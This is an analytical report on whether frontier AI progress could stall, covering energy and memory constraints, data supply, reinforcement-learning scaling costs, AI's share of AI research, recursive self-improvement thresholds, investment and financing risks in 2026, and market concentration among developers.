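In late 2025, *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* noted that discussion still focused mostly on shortages of AI chips, although the supply of power, along with cooling and grid capacity, was quickly becoming the tightest limit. Bengio and colleagues reported a few months later that the largest training runs could need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Even so, Bengio and colleagues concluded that compute per model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without hitting a fundamental limit in energy production or chip manufacturing.

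These assessments are compatible. A country can generate enough electricity for AI in total and still be unable to deliver several gigawatts to one site when a developer wants it. Bengio and colleagues ruled out a limit on what is technically feasible, which doesn't mean that companies will build everything in time or be willing to pay for it.

Heat and power delivery also directly limit performance inside the machines, according to *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a study of AI hardware, and stacking chips makes the heat harder to remove. The study's other main concern is memory. A processor has to fetch a model's parameters and intermediate results from memory chips, and these transfers now account for most of the energy and delay in both training and use. A faster processor therefore helps little, because it spends more of its time waiting for data.

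Designers can ease the memory limit by compressing models or arranging calculations so that data travels less. The limit therefore depends partly on algorithms, which makes progress on it hard to predict from hardware trends. The supply of memory chips is a separate constraint because only a few manufacturers make the advanced kind that AI processors need. Relieving one constraint tends to expose another. A developer that obtains more chips needs more power for them, and even with enough power, its network may not move data between the chips fast enough.

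Longer construction times could slow the growth of compute even if every component were available and no project failed. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that compute growth will slow because lead times are getting longer. A developer that builds a series of data centres, each five times as powerful as the last, increases its compute fivefold a year if each takes a year to build, but only about 2.2-fold a year if each takes two. The second rate is half the first on a logarithmic scale, so by the formula above, the growth of the time horizon would also halve.

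### The stock of human text

A shortage of text was the limit that worried people most in early 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited an estimate that the world had about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Developers were training leading models on around 15 trillion, a twentieth of that. If datasets grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years, around 2028. Caputo thought the shortage might already explain the reports of disappointing pre-training runs in late 2024.

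By February 2026 the expected date was slightly later. Bengio and colleagues judged that training data could keep growing exponentially until around 2030, but said its availability after that was unclear. They counted synthetic data as well as human text, so the later date doesn't mean that more human text had been found.

Developers can stretch the supply of data in other ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of the same data. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks needs little new human text, but it needs more compute. By one estimate, a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute from reinforcement learning as from predicting text.

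### Ord on reinforcement learning

That estimate comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has made the most detailed case that the recent sources of progress are running out. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) begins with two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one chart, giving the model about 100 times as much compute for its answers raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. On the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

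The second line is about half as steep as the first. Since both charts have logarithmic scales, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase on the first would take 100 times 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this rule, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared this with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much compute when answering to match the gain from one such step. Doubling the number of zeros in that figure, from three to six, gives a million times as much reinforcement learning compute for the same gain.

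Developers could accept such poor returns at first because they were using so little compute for reinforcement learning. Ord gives the example of a tenfold increase from o1 to o3, which might have raised total training compute from 1.01 times the amount used for pre-training to 1.1 times. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as it seemed to for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025, another tenfold increase raises the total from two units to eleven, or 5.5 times as much. Each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. For Grok 4, a gain the size of a full GPT step would require a million times its training compute, which Ord calculated would use five years of the whole world's electricity production.

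Ord thought a further tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, but that it would be the last cheap one. The ECI has since kept rising at about the same rate, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5. That record is hard to reconcile with an imminent stall. But Ord's claim was mainly about cost, and the index doesn't measure what developers spent on those gains or how much of them came from reinforcement learning.

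Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts, so Ord estimated the slopes from a few unlabelled points. The slopes also depend on the training method. In a study at much smaller scale, performance rose with compute more than twice as fast under one reinforcement learning method as under another. OpenAI had little reason to economise early on, when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so newer methods are probably more efficient.

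This weakens Ord's estimate more than his overall argument. Even if a better method doubled the slope, so that scaling up reinforcement learning improved performance as much as scaling up answering-time compute, a gain the size of one GPT generation would still take about 1,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Developers couldn't repeat that increase many times, so further gains of that size would have to come mostly from better tasks and methods. Neither Ord's charts nor Epoch AI's reply can be used to forecast those improvements.

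### The cost of longer answers

Developers can spread the one-time cost of training a model over many users, but someone has to pay for the compute behind every answer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether METR's time horizons were growing partly because of rising spending on each task. He divided the model's cost for a task by the time the task would take a person, which gave an hourly rate he could compare with a software engineer's wage.

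On a METR chart of cost and performance, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, roughly what a human engineer costs. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of about an hour and a half, the limit of its abilities, where it failed half the time. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. If that pattern continued, AI might be able to do month-long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them.

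Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covered few models, and he suspected that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high. A higher hourly rate for harder work also doesn't necessarily indicate waste, because people who can do difficult tasks charge more too.

Epoch AI argues that these costs don't last. It roughly estimates that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do as well, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Better chips, more concise reasoning and distillation into smaller models each account for part of the trend. Epoch AI adds that distilled models can be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the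 trend may look better than it is.

The two positions are mostly about different models. Ord describes the best system on the day it comes out, while Epoch AI describes how quickly that system's abilities become cheap. Together, their figures can be used to estimate how long a new ability takes to become affordable. At $350 an hour, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as an engineer, and at Epoch AI's rates that gap would close in six to eight months. If a future model cost 100 times as much as a person, the wait would be two to three years. Employers would then still see AI improve, but later than METR's charts suggest.

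### How fast algorithms are improving

Algorithmic progress has so far been about as important as compute, but estimates of its speed differ widely because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, 2019–2026 | about 2.5x | calculated from Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training compute needed for equal performance | 2–6x | Bengio and colleagues |
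| Progress implied by time horizons, including gains after pre-training | 3.5x (95% interval: 1.9–37x) | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Cost of running a model at a fixed capability, including cheaper chips | 5–10x | Epoch AI |

The first row covers only one old standard for one stage of training. The last row includes hardware, so it overstates the contribution of algorithms. The estimate from time horizons is the broadest measure of better training, but its interval ranges from a modest rate to an extraordinary one.

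The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on which horizon trend is used. Whitfill and colleagues used horizon data up to 2025. With the newer four-month doubling time, their value of 0.454 for $\gamma$ and fivefold annual growth in compute, the same equation gives algorithmic progress of about 20-fold a year. Much of that is probably not better algorithms in the usual sense, because the figure includes anything that lengthens the horizon without adding to training compute, such as longer answers.

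Whether better algorithms could make up for a shortage of compute depends on what produces them. If a developer's data centres take two years to build, so that its compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would have to raise its algorithmic progress from 3.5-fold a year to about 7.8-fold to keep effective compute growing at the old rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress instead eventually falls to about 1.9-fold a year, because experiments become scarcer too. Developers could avoid this only if something other than experimental compute started producing better algorithms, and the obvious candidate is AI.

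### How much AI research AI is doing

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" refers to AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

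IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Using Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness, because a consistent bias could make the figures too high or too low, though it wouldn't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which could provide a check.

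The index measures who does the work, which is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Suppose all research tasks take equally long and are done one after another, and AI completes 26% of them instantly. The project then takes 74% of the original time, so research is only about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the tasks that haven't been sped up limit the overall speedup. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

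The tasks that AI does may also be the easier ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. A new model may bring a burst of easy improvements and leave people with the difficult ones. If so, counting the improvements AI has made would overstate how much it can speed up the remaining work.

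The contest to train a small language model quickly, which METR adapted for its test of Claude Opus 5.5, gives some evidence for this. According to The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that each further one-percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions. A model that spent the full amount would have needed to speed up training by about 4% to match human value for money.

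Results on narrower research tasks have been much better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is a useful part of research, but it starts from an idea that someone has already had and shown to work.

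### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Cunningham and colleagues set out when this loop would keep accelerating even if developers added no more compute or staff. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ideas}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}}\times\varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1$$

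The first term is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the rate at which researchers improve them. It is usually below 1, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. The product is the indirect effect through AI, where better algorithms make a model more capable ($\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$) and a more capable model speeds up algorithmic research ($\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$). With invented values of 0.3 for the first term, 0.5 for $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ and 0.8 for $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$, the total is 0.7, so each round of improvement gives a smaller boost than the last. If $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$ doubled to 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate by itself.

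Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From developers' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent rate, a 9% gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times for a 15% gain.

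On this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration. It also seems to be getting stronger, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. In a July note on the paper from METR (2026), two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The estimate depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong by more than the difference between 9% and 15%.

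Below the threshold, progress could fade gradually rather than stall, even if compute stopped growing altogether. Suppose algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year when compute froze, and the total in the formula was 0.5. They would still be improving about 1.7-fold a year after two years and about 1.35-fold after five. A lower total would make this progress fade sooner, and the gains from bigger training runs would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

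Above the threshold, a shortage of chips would matter much less, at least until the loop met its own bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including experimental compute, data and the human judgement needed to choose promising ideas. AI might also get much better at the narrow task of improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, in which case developers could measure an acceleration that hardly affected anyone else.

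The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its trends have not flattened so far. That is weak evidence about future limits, since a curve that will eventually level off can look exponential for years. The main disagreement is over whether AI researchers can substitute for experiments. Whitfill took part in both lines of work, and the two models differ mostly on this point. In the earlier model, compute is the only input that limits research, so slower compute growth directly slows capability gains. In the later one, more capable AI can raise the rate of discovery while compute stays fixed.

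Developers have data that would help decide between them. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI models. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produced, which is closer to the quantity in the formula than the share of tasks AI led.

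## Whether investment could collapse

Compute can keep multiplying only if somebody keeps paying for it, and AI still earns much less than companies spend on it. If revenue doesn't catch up, lenders and shareholders may stop providing money. Companies would then buy fewer chips, and compute would grow more slowly. Bengio and colleagues write that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will remain important. They consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, for example because of bottlenecks in data or energy. A shortage of money could have the same effect.

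Growth in AI compute could slow even if spending did not collapse. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute doubles every seven months. At that rate, the stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. If companies installed the same amount the next year, the stock would grow 1.7-fold. If they installed half as much, it would grow 1.35-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those are about 44% and 25% of the previous growth rate. Investors could therefore cause a marked slowdown just by refusing to increase their spending each year, although better chips would soften the effect.

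### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure of $720 to $740 billion for 2026, mainly on data centres and chips, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' own guidance. In January, that guidance came to about $640 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. The difference from the top of Fitzgerald's range matches the $88.1 billion that SpaceX plans to invest this year, a figure Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays from the Financial Times. For 2027, Bank of America estimates that the biggest data-centre owners could spend up to $1,163 billion, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili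 record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports.

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for this investment with cash from their existing businesses. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) compares operating cash with capital spending at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations generated $542.9 billion and their capital spending was $556.9 billion. This was the first time that capital spending had exceeded operating cash in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over.

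The developers' own finances are harder to establish. The 2026 figures are probably all unaudited, because auditors normally examine a US company's annual accounts in full but give quarterly ones only a lighter review. Anthropic's are the most reliable, because a company is legally liable for what it puts in a share prospectus. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) takes them from the amended prospectus. For OpenAI, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats press accounts of an investor presentation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) carries a Wall Street Journal report, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) summarises one from The Information. Both reports rely largely on unnamed people.

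| Figure | Amount | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | company filing | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | company filing | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic purchase and lease commitments | $895 billion | company filing | The Tech Portal |
| OpenAI revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | press accounts of a presentation | PYMNTS |
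| OpenAI operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | unnamed source | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI run rate, end of September | close to $50 billion | stated by its finance chief | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI run rate, end of November | $50 billion | unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI computing commitments to 2030 | about $750 billion | press report | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI cash burn, 2026 and 2027 | $45 billion and $40 billion | unnamed sources, projections | CNA |

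A run rate scales recent revenue to a full year. OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product use, so the result exceeds booked revenue whenever sales are growing. Four quarters like OpenAI's last one would bring in $40 billion, not $50 billion. The same calculation for Anthropic gives $68 billion.

Anthropic's net loss looks much worse than its cash position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times the revenue. The loss came largely from bonds that investors could convert into Anthropic shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The bonds rose in value with the company, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz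 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same six months.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The company reportedly expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If its revenue run rate started that year at $50 billion and grew at a steady rate, it would have to reach about $190 billion by December to meet that target. But the run rate didn't grow at all in October and November 2026, and by the end of November it was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter.

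The projected burn of $40 billion depends on that growth. Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply spending of about $145 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI cut nothing, it would burn about $95 billion in 2027. At that rate, the roughly $130 billion it said it had at the end of September would last less than a year and a half. OpenAI would cut costs or raise money before it ran out. Some costs would fall automatically if customers used its models less than planned, and compute is an obvious place to save the rest.

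The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources largely blame the flat sales on the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, one disappointing release can quickly affect a developer's finances, and a technical slowdown that led to several in a row could leave developers short of money for their next models.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money that developers spend comes from their suppliers. In supplier financing, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy chips or rent computing from it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that then buys $10 billion worth of its chips, it reports $10 billion in sales, but the cash is its own money coming back, so it has in effect exchanged chips for shares in the developer.

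When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion in shares privately. All six make or design AI chips or rent out computing power. Nearly all of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is for compute and infrastructure, but it is unclear how much of that will go to these six companies.

The $26 billion is about 3% of those commitments but 37% of the $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Supplier financing can therefore help a developer through the next year or so, but over a longer period customers or other investors have to pay.

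A supplier may have good reasons to invest in a promising developer that buys its products, and shares, unlike loans, never have to be repaid. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses a customer and the value of its shares at the same time, and has less money to support anyone else. The practice now extends to much larger companies. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to issue $95 billion in securities.

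Oracle looks more exposed than the other large companies. OpenAI is a major customer, and in June 2026 S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). If OpenAI bought less computing than it had promised, Oracle would have less income to pay its lenders, who might then refuse to finance other data centres.

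### A model of boom and bust

A market can also overshoot without fraud or an outside shock. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) shows how, using a model of supply $x$, unmet demand $y$ and investment $z$. A dot over a variable means its rate of change.

$$\dot{x} = bz - dx$$

Investment creates supply at rate $b$, and supply decays at rate $d$.

$$\dot{y} = ry\left(1-\frac{y}{u}\right) - \alpha xy$$

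Demand recovers at rate $r$ towards the size of the market, $u$, and falls as supply meets it.

$$\dot{z} = \alpha xy - cz$$

Investment rises with the amount of demand that supply is meeting, $\alpha xy$, and drains away at rate $c$.

These equations give the level of demand at which investment just sustains itself. Suppose supply has settled at the level that current investment supports, so that $bz = dx$ and $x = bz/d$. Putting this into the third equation gives

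$$\dot{z} = cz\left(\frac{y}{y^*} - 1\right), \qquad y^* = \frac{cd}{\alpha b}$$

Investment grows when demand is above $y^*$ and shrinks when demand is below it. In Roman and Bertolotti's example, $b$ is 0.025, $c$ and $d$ are both 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the market size is 100, which makes $y^*$ equal to 20. At a demand of 40, new investment arrives twice as fast as old investment is lost, and at a demand of 10 it arrives half as fast.

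Overshoot comes from the delay between investing and supplying. At first, unmet demand is high and supply is low, so investment grows quickly. By the time unmet demand has fallen to 20, investment is near its peak and keeps adding supply the market no longer needs. Unmet demand therefore drops well below 20 and investment collapses. Supply then decays until unmet demand recovers, and the cycle can start again. Data centres have a similar delay, because companies order them based on current demand and may wait a year or two for them to open.

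The size of $\alpha$ matters most. Below 0.001, the critical level is higher than the whole market, so investment never takes hold. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the swings die out and the market settles. Above about 0.005, investment responds so strongly to sales that the swings continue indefinitely.

Roman and Bertolotti then link several technologies, so that growth in one enlarges the market for those linked to it. With enough investment, or strong enough links, the booms and busts become irregular and generally get bigger, until demand collapses to zero.

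They compare their models by eye with data on microprocessor performance, progress in large language models and 6.1 million sales of NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) from 2017 to 2021. Only the NFT data show repeated busts, and many other models could produce curves of that shape. The chip and language-model data measure technical progress, so they don't test the equations for investment.

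The model can't predict when a bust would happen. Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, without fitting them to AI, and its units of time don't correspond to months or years. In the irregular version, tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. Roman and Bertolotti call the model "not predictive in a temporal sense" but think it makes a winter "structurally plausible". That is a modest conclusion, since the same equations also produce a stable market and nobody has measured which side of the threshold AI is on. The model also leaves out cash reserves and debt, which may determine how long companies can carry on after demand disappoints.

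### Reasons investment might hold up

Revenue is growing very fast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48%. In April, Microsoft's AI products had a revenue run rate of $37 billion, more than double that of a year before (City AM, *Big Tech results*).

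Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because a developer's payment for rented computing is both a cost for the developer and revenue for the cloud company. The same problem affects contracts for future work. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of these contracts in April, nearly double the figure three months earlier. Such contracts are firmer than forecasts, but they are worth little if the customers run out of money.

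Revenue from final customers is a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. If everything the four biggest spenders buy in 2026 lasted six years, it would lose about $123 billion in value a year, and electricity, staff and interest would add to that cost. The comparison is rough because much of the equipment serves other cloud customers, search and advertising, and buildings outlast chips, but it counts only one year's purchases. Revenue has to keep growing quickly just to justify what companies have already bought.

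A stronger reason to doubt a collapse is the wealth of the companies that pay for most of the data centres. On Murugaboopathy's figures, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could have paid their dividends and covered about 91% of their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 from operating cash, without borrowing or selling new shares. Bank of America estimates a shortfall of about $163 billion for 2027. If the companies couldn't raise that money and cut their spending by the same amount, they would still spend about a trillion dollars, well above the 2026 total.

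The averages hide big differences between companies. Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was almost 80% more than the cash its operations generated, so without outside money or reserves it would have had to cut that spending by 44%. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after its capital spending. The calculation assumes that the companies' other businesses stay healthy, but a recession could reduce cloud and advertising revenue while AI was disappointing investors.

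Governments are a less dependable source of support. They have strategic reasons to keep AI development going at home and could guarantee loans or buy computing time. Roman and Bertolotti recommend public funding for basic research during downturns, which could preserve the search for new methods at modest cost. But no ordinary research budget could replace $740 billion a year of private spending. Governments may also want AI but be unwilling to rescue a particular developer. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over the military use of its models.

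### The dot-com bust and what survives a crash

Use of a technology can keep growing after share prices collapse, as it did after the dot-com bust. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by about 78%. Yet the number of internet users worldwide rose from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Investors were right about the internet's importance but paid too much for companies such as Cisco, and many startups ran out of money before their markets grew.

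The falls of autumn 2026 were small by comparison. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in October, a drop of about 6%.

AI use could survive a crash in much the same way. Trained models and data centres would still run. A bankrupt owner's creditors would probably sell a working data centre rather than scrap it, and a buyer who paid a fraction of the original price could charge less for computing, which might make AI cheaper for some customers.

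AI progress might not withstand a collapse in investment as well as the internet's growth did after 2000. More people could join the internet then partly because telecoms companies had already laid a lot of optical fibre, which stays useful for decades, whereas technology companies usually write off servers over about five or six years. More importantly, frontier developers need their supply of compute to keep multiplying, and old data centres can't provide that. If companies installed no new AI chips for a year, the world's stock would end the year at about 30% of the level implied by the current trend.

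Surviving developers could make up part of the difference by buying or renting computing hardware that others had abandoned. Falling customer demand would also free chips for research. One or two developers might then train larger models than before even though total compute had stopped growing, but they could gain from concentrating existing compute in this way only once or twice.

### Few funders and sudden decisions

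The number of funders affects how likely a collapse is and how fast it would happen. Four companies account for most of the spending, and Amazon alone plans about 30% of their total. Because they have other profitable businesses, they can keep spending through a bad quarter that would put a startup out of business. They can also keep spending for a while when their shareholders object. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in July after it raised its 2026 spending forecast. It kept the higher forecast when it reported its October results, and its shares then fell 13%. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders can sell their shares but cannot force a spending cut by vote.

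Because so few organisations make the funding decisions, investment can also change quickly. Suppose each of four funders has a 10% chance of making a deep cut in a given year. The chance that all four cut in the same year is 0.01% if they decide independently, but 10% if they all react to the same bad news. Today's funders are much closer to the second case because they sell similar services, watch one another's spending and, in some cases, own shares in the same developers. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so a fall in its value would hurt both.

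Roman and Bertolotti's model gives this worry some support. When a few highly connected technologies dominate the model's network, booms and busts begin at lower levels of investment, because these hubs spread a local boom to the technologies connected to them. But the hubs are technologies, not funders, so the result applies to funders only by analogy.

Having few funders probably makes a collapse in investment less likely in any one year but more abrupt if it comes. This is a judgement based on the companies' circumstances rather than past cases, because no earlier AI boom depended on a handful of companies this rich.

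Share listings are now bringing in many more investors. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows. Anthropic's shares later fell below the offer price, then recovered to 45% above it by early December.

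Swings like these don't take money away from a company that has already sold its shares. Anthropic has raised $107.3 billion from the public offering and the suppliers' $26 billion, on top of the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September. The total is more than three times what its commitments require within twelve months. A share price crash in early 2027 would therefore be unlikely to interrupt its purchases straight away, though it would make its next fundraising round harder.

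OpenAI has yet to face the same test. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), and in November it was still aiming for 2027. It has cut its latest private funding round from a planned $30 billion to $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT-Gründer OpenAI will Umsatzsprung auf über 100 Milliarden Dollar* (cash.ch, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Investors have become more cautious about OpenAI but are far from abandoning it, as the round still values the company at $1.25 trillion, up from about $850 billion in March.

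## How concentrated frontier development is and what that does to research

Four companies account for most of the spending on AI data centres, and three companies have built every model that has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since March 2023. Many other organisations also train strong models, so whether frontier development counts as concentrated depends on the measure. Concentration matters for a possible stall because, if only a few organisations can advance the frontier, progress there stops once those few fail or hold back. It may also affect how much research companies do and how varied that research is.

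### One index, several answers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of firms' market shares in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A market with one firm at 50% and five at 10% has an HHI of 2,500 + 500 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, in this case 3.3. American antitrust agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

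Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) puts the stages of AI's supply chain on this scale. The last row of the table is a separate calculation based on Epoch AI's record of ECI scores.

| What the index covers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models produced, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
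| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Models that set ECI records, March 2023 to September 2026 | about 5,770 | 1.7 |

The figure of 490 depends on a broad definition of a frontier model. Epoch AI's data include 164 such models for 2025, roughly one every two days, and few of them were ever the best in the world. The figure is good evidence that many organisations can build a strong model, but it doesn't show how many can build the strongest.

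OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to the model they choose. No model provider had as much as a fifth of its traffic. But people who use OpenRouter are unusually likely to compare models and switch, and its data exclude anything typed directly into ChatGPT or Claude. Models from Chinese companies received about 66% of the traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic unless OpenRouter's customers are unusual.

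Counting ECI records gives the opposite impression. OpenAI made 19 of the 26 models that set one, Anthropic made five and Google two. Sibling models inflate the resulting HHI, because a developer can set two records with essentially one advance by releasing a standard and a stronger version of the same model. If OpenAI's 19 records represented only ten separate advances, the index would be about 4,460. With only three companies setting records, it could not be lower than 3,333, the value for equal shares.

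A count of records also exaggerates how much the frontier depends on the leader, because a company half a point behind isn't counted. When GPT-6 Astra set the latest record in September 2026, it scored 4.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is less than four months of progress at the recent rate. If OpenAI had dropped out just before that release, the public frontier would have been a few months further back, and the other developers could have continued from there.

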